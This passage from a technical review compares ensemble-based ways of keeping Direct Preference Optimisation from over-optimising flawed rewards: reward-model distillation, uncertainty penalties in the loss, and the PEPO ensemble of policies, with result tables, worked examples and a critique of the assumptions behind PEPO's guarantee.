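They also trained policies on Anthropic's helpfulness data without adding a bias. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google language model, judged the responses:

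| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against the initial policy | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Single-model distillation against the initial policy | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| Ensemble distillation against the initial policy | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| Single-model distillation against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |
| Ensemble distillation against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |

Single-model distillation tied with DPO, and the ensemble led by less than three points. This suggests that the benefit depends on a bias that not all of the ensemble's members share.

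### Penalising uncertain responses

Houliston and colleagues put the disagreement between reward models into the DPO loss. They trained five GPT-2 reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data, each on a random 90% of the pairs. Any two models shared at least 80% of the pairs, so their scores were unlikely to differ much. The ensemble agreed with 66% of the human labels on the test set.

Let $u(y)$ be the standard deviation of the members' scores for a response. Subtracting it from the reward in the RLHF objective leads to the loss

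$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat m + u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big)$$

A second version adds the two uncertainties instead of subtracting one from the other. The effect is easiest to see in the weight that each pair's gradient gets at the start of training, when $\hat m = 0$. The table uses the four responses from the earlier example, where the three reward models agree on A and C but have standard deviations of 2.01 on B and 2.45 on D:

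| Pair | Ordinary DPO | Difference of uncertainties | Sum of uncertainties | Unanimity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Keeps |
| B over C | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Keeps |
| B over D | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.01 | Keeps |
| A over D | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.08 | Drops |

The difference version gives A over D almost eight times the weight of B over C, while the filter drops A over D and keeps B over C. They differ because the filter drops pairs whose labels may be wrong, while the penalty steers the policy away from responses that may be bad.

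The sum version comes closest to down-weighting doubtful pairs, but it gives almost no weight to B over D, even though the three models nearly agree on that comparison. Adding the standard deviations gives the largest spread the margin could have, which is correct only if the scores for the two responses move in exactly opposite directions.

With hard labels, neither version changes where training leads, because the loss keeps falling as $\hat m$ grows, whatever constant is added to $\hat m$. The penalty only makes DPO fit some pairs sooner and others later. DPO can still reach the degenerate policies that Fisch and colleagues describe.

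The third version, which Houliston and colleagues recommend, multiplies each reward by $e^{-u(y)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(e^{u(y_w)/\tau}\,\hat r_\theta(y_w) - e^{u(y_l)/\tau}\,\hat r_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

Two equal uncertainties no longer cancel. However, the multiplication shrinks rewards towards zero, which is pessimistic only for positive rewards. Halving a reward of −2 gives −1, so a bad response gets a higher score when the ensemble is unsure about it. Since Bradley-Terry training does not fix the zero point, it is also partly arbitrary which rewards are negative.

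This loss also gives uncertain responses a larger gradient at the start of training, although the aim was to reduce it. The effect reverses later, because the loss levels off at a smaller implicit reward. If all responses were equally uncertain, the method would be ordinary DPO with a larger $\beta$. In an overview table in the paper, the exponent in the loss has the opposite sign, which would reduce the early gradient.

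### Results with the penalty

The policy was GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. The table gives the average reward of its responses to 500 test prompts, and to the 50 of them whose dataset responses had the highest total uncertainty. The penalised versions use the middle of three strengths, which worked best overall:

| Training | All 500 prompts | 50 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −0.026 | −0.253 |
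| Ordinary DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Difference of uncertainties | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| Sum of uncertainties | 0.042 | −0.349 |
| Multiplied rewards | 0.099 | −0.083 |

With standard errors of about 0.011 on the full set, the multiplied version is clearly ahead of ordinary DPO, but the difference version is not. Ordinary DPO hardly improved on supervised fine-tuning, so the baseline was weak. Part of the multiplied version's gain might come from its larger effective $\beta$, which averages about 0.78 compared with 0.6 for the baseline. The search for the baseline's $\beta$ included 0.6 and 1 but nothing in between.

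A bigger problem is that the same ensemble supplied the penalty and scored the responses, so an error shared by its members would not show up in the rewards. One of the published examples seems to contain such an error. When asked which herbs cure cancer, a policy trained with the mildest difference penalty listed raisins and "Lampshade" among its herbal supplements. The ensemble scored this answer at 3.1, compared with 0.65 for the dataset's chosen answer, which warned against treating cancer with herbs. The reported spread was nearly the same for both answers, 0.27 and 0.25, so the error could not be detected from the ensemble's disagreement.

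Houliston and colleagues did not train a policy on data with the uncertain pairs removed. Their closest test of down-weighting was the sum version, which beat ordinary DPO overall but did worse on the uncertain prompts, where caution should have helped most. This is weak evidence against down-weighting, because the policy was tiny, the scores were proxies, and the sum is a crude measure of uncertainty about a pair.

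### Several policies and their lowest probability

An ensemble can also consist of policies. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the preference pairs into $L$ separate subsets and train one DPO policy on each. They call the method PEPO, for pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation. It needs no explicit reward model, because each policy has its own implicit reward. To answer a prompt, PEPO samples from

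$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \min_{\ell}\; \pi_\ell(y \mid x)\, e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}$$

where $\zeta_\ell(x)$ removes each policy's offset for the prompt. This is the policy that maximises the lowest of the $L$ implicit rewards minus a KL penalty, so it applies the worst-case rule of Coste and colleagues without a reinforcement-learning stage.

Suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and another gives them 40%, 10% and 50%. Leaving the offsets aside, the lower values for each response are 40%, 10% and 10%, which rescale to 67%, 17% and 17%. Averaging the two policies gives 45%, 25% and 30%, so the minimum puts more weight on the first response, which is likely under both policies.

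This could suppress responses that no pair covers. In the tree experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, repeated DPO runs moved probability outside the data in different ways, so the minimum would suppress a response that only some of the policies favour. It would not suppress one that they all favour, like "cat cat cat" in the word-count example. If one reward model labelled all the pairs, policies trained on separate subsets would also share any bias in its labels.

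PEPO can sample from this distribution by rejection sampling. It draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the minimum to that policy's probability. In the example, it accepts 60% of draws. The more the policies disagree, the longer it takes to get an answer. A faster version takes the minimum for each token and rescales at every step. This only approximates the distribution, but Barla and colleagues used it for most of their experiments.

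### What the guarantee requires

Their theorem compares the output with any other policy $\pi^*$ and depends on how well the data cover that policy:

$$C^* = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that the responses in the dataset came from. In one of the paper's simulations, three responses make up 4%, 93% and 3% of the data, and the second is the best. For a policy that always gives the second response, $C^*$ is $1/0.93$, or about 1.08. Guarantees for ordinary DPO depend on the worst value over all policies, which here is $1/0.03$, or about 33, and comes from always giving the third response, which no good policy would do.

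Barla and colleagues' bound on the shortfall in regularised reward scales as $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs, so four times as much data halves the bound. Unlike other methods with similar guarantees, PEPO does not require $\pi_{\text{data}}$ or a policy close to it, which is an advantage when the responses come from proprietary models whose probabilities are not public.

The guarantee still requires the data to contain the responses that a good policy would give. It also holds only for a finite list of prompts and responses, and only if training can set the probability of each response separately. The amount of data required grows with the square of the number of possible responses, and a language model has far too many for the theorem to show how much data is enough. For one prompt and 20 possible responses, the theorem's formula gives 32 policies at 95% confidence, far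 more than the three that worked best in the paper's simulation of that size.

Synthetic pairs violate other assumptions of the theorem. It assumes that both responses are ordinary samples and that the label is drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward. West-of-N selects responses with extreme scores and always marks the higher-scored one as chosen. Even if the responses were ordinary samples and the labels were drawn at random, the "true" reward in the guarantee would be the reward model's score, including its errors.

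### Training with and without the ensemble of policies

Barla and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. With ordinary DPO, the win rate against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2 rose for a few epochs and then dropped. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best checkpoint. PEPO used two policies for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama, and its win rate rose and then levelled off. Using more than two policies for the 7-billion-parameter models lowered the win rate because each policy had less data.

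They also compared PEPO with two cautious variants of DPO that use a single policy. One replaces the KL penalty with a stronger measure of divergence ($\chi^2$PO), and the other adds a supervised fine-tuning term (SFT+DPO). The win rates are from each method's best epoch:

| Model | PEPO | $\chi^2$PO | SFT+DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

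The leads of four points or more exceed the standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points. This is the best evidence among the three methods that an ensemble can make DPO more robust, because the judge was not used in training.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from pessimism. For the rejection-sampling version, Barla and colleagues replaced the minimum with the policies' mean probability minus $\eta$ standard deviations. The theory requires $\eta = \sqrt{L-1}$, or 1.41 for three policies, but they found that a much smaller value, such as 0.1, worked better. With $\eta = 0.1$, the rule is close to plain averaging, which also accounted for most of the ensemble's benefit in best-of-n sampling.

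With three subsets and the same batch size, each PEPO policy makes a third as many updates per epoch as an ordinary DPO policy trained on all the pairs. PEPO could therefore appear more stable partly because any instability takes more epochs to show up. Training a single DPO policy on a third of the data would show how large this effect is.

### What a filter gives up

None of the three papers compares its method with an ensemble filter, so the choice between them rests on how they work:

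| Method | Does the size of the uncertainty survive? | Are pairs lost? | Extra computation | Restraint on responses outside the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble filter | No, each pair stays or goes | Yes | Scoring by several reward models | None |
| Ensemble distillation | The size of each margin survives, but disagreement only affects which model the policy matches | No | Scoring by several reward models, plus samples from the reference policy | Some, from the KL penalty |
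| Uncertainty penalty | Yes, in the weight of each pair | No | Scoring by several reward models | None |
| PEPO | Yes, in the differences between the policies' probabilities | No, but each policy trains on only a share | Several policies at every use of the model | Some, where the policies differ |

The largest extra computation in each of the first three methods is training the reward models and scoring the responses. If a developer already has those scores, distillation takes little more compute than filtering and doesn't require choosing a cut-off. This makes it the most natural alternative for a synthetic pipeline, which already produces reward margins but discards them when it converts them to hard labels.

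PEPO requires extra computation when generating text, because it has to run every policy for each token. Memory use grows slowly with the number of policies, since they share one frozen model and differ only in small adapters, each adding roughly 0.5 to 1.5% of the parameters. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights that a developer could train further, so Barla and colleagues recommend it only as the last step of training. Filtering the data leaves the rest of the pipeline unchanged, and training then produces an ordinary model that can go through another round of DPO.

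A developer could also combine filtering with distillation, dropping the prompts on which the ensemble is unsure about every response and using distillation to keep the size of the margins on the rest.
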